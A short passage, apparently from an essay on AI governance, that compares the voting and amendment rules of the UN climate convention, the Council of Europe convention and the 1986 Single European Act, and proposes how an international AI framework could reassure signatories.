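The reply holds if governments actually settle the procedure. The members of the UN climate convention could not agree on a voting rule at their first conference in 1995 and have never adopted one, so they take nearly all their decisions by consensus. Oil-exporting countries were among those that resisted majority voting. The Council of Europe's convention has an amendment procedure, but it requires every party's acceptance, which makes the rules about as hard to update as they were to write.

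Leaving the content open also makes some governments less willing to sign, because accepting majority voting on unknown future rules is riskier than accepting a fixed text, even one that may become outdated. When governments signed in 1986, the White Paper had been public for eight months, so they could see most of what they would be voting on. They had also exempted their most sensitive subjects from majority voting. An AI framework could offer similar reassurance by publishing a first list of measures before anyone signs and naming the subjects, such as military systems, on which no majority could bind a member.
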